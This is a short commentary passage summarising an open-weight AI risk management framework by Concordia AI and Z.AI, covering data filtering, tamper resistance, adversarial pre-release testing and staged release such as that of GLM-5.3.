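In November 2026 Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a company that releases open-weight models, published a guide for developers, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. In it, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) rate data filtering highest. They call it one of the most durable defences available, though incomplete, and note that researchers do not yet know which training texts produce which abilities.

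They are less favourable about defences added after pretraining. They repeat the judgement of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that this work is promising but hard to make robust, and they call tamper resistance one of the central open technical problems for open-weight models. They also see promise in encrypting the weights or tying them to approved hardware, but nobody has demonstrated either on a frontier model.

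This seems a fair reading of the evidence, and it comes from a group that includes a company with a commercial interest in releasing weights. Tse and colleagues conclude from it that before releasing a model, a developer should have testers attack the safeguards as hard as a well-funded opponent would, and judge the risk by what the altered model can do. If the risk is too high, the developer can release the model in stages. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, giving selected security partners access first and publishing the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.
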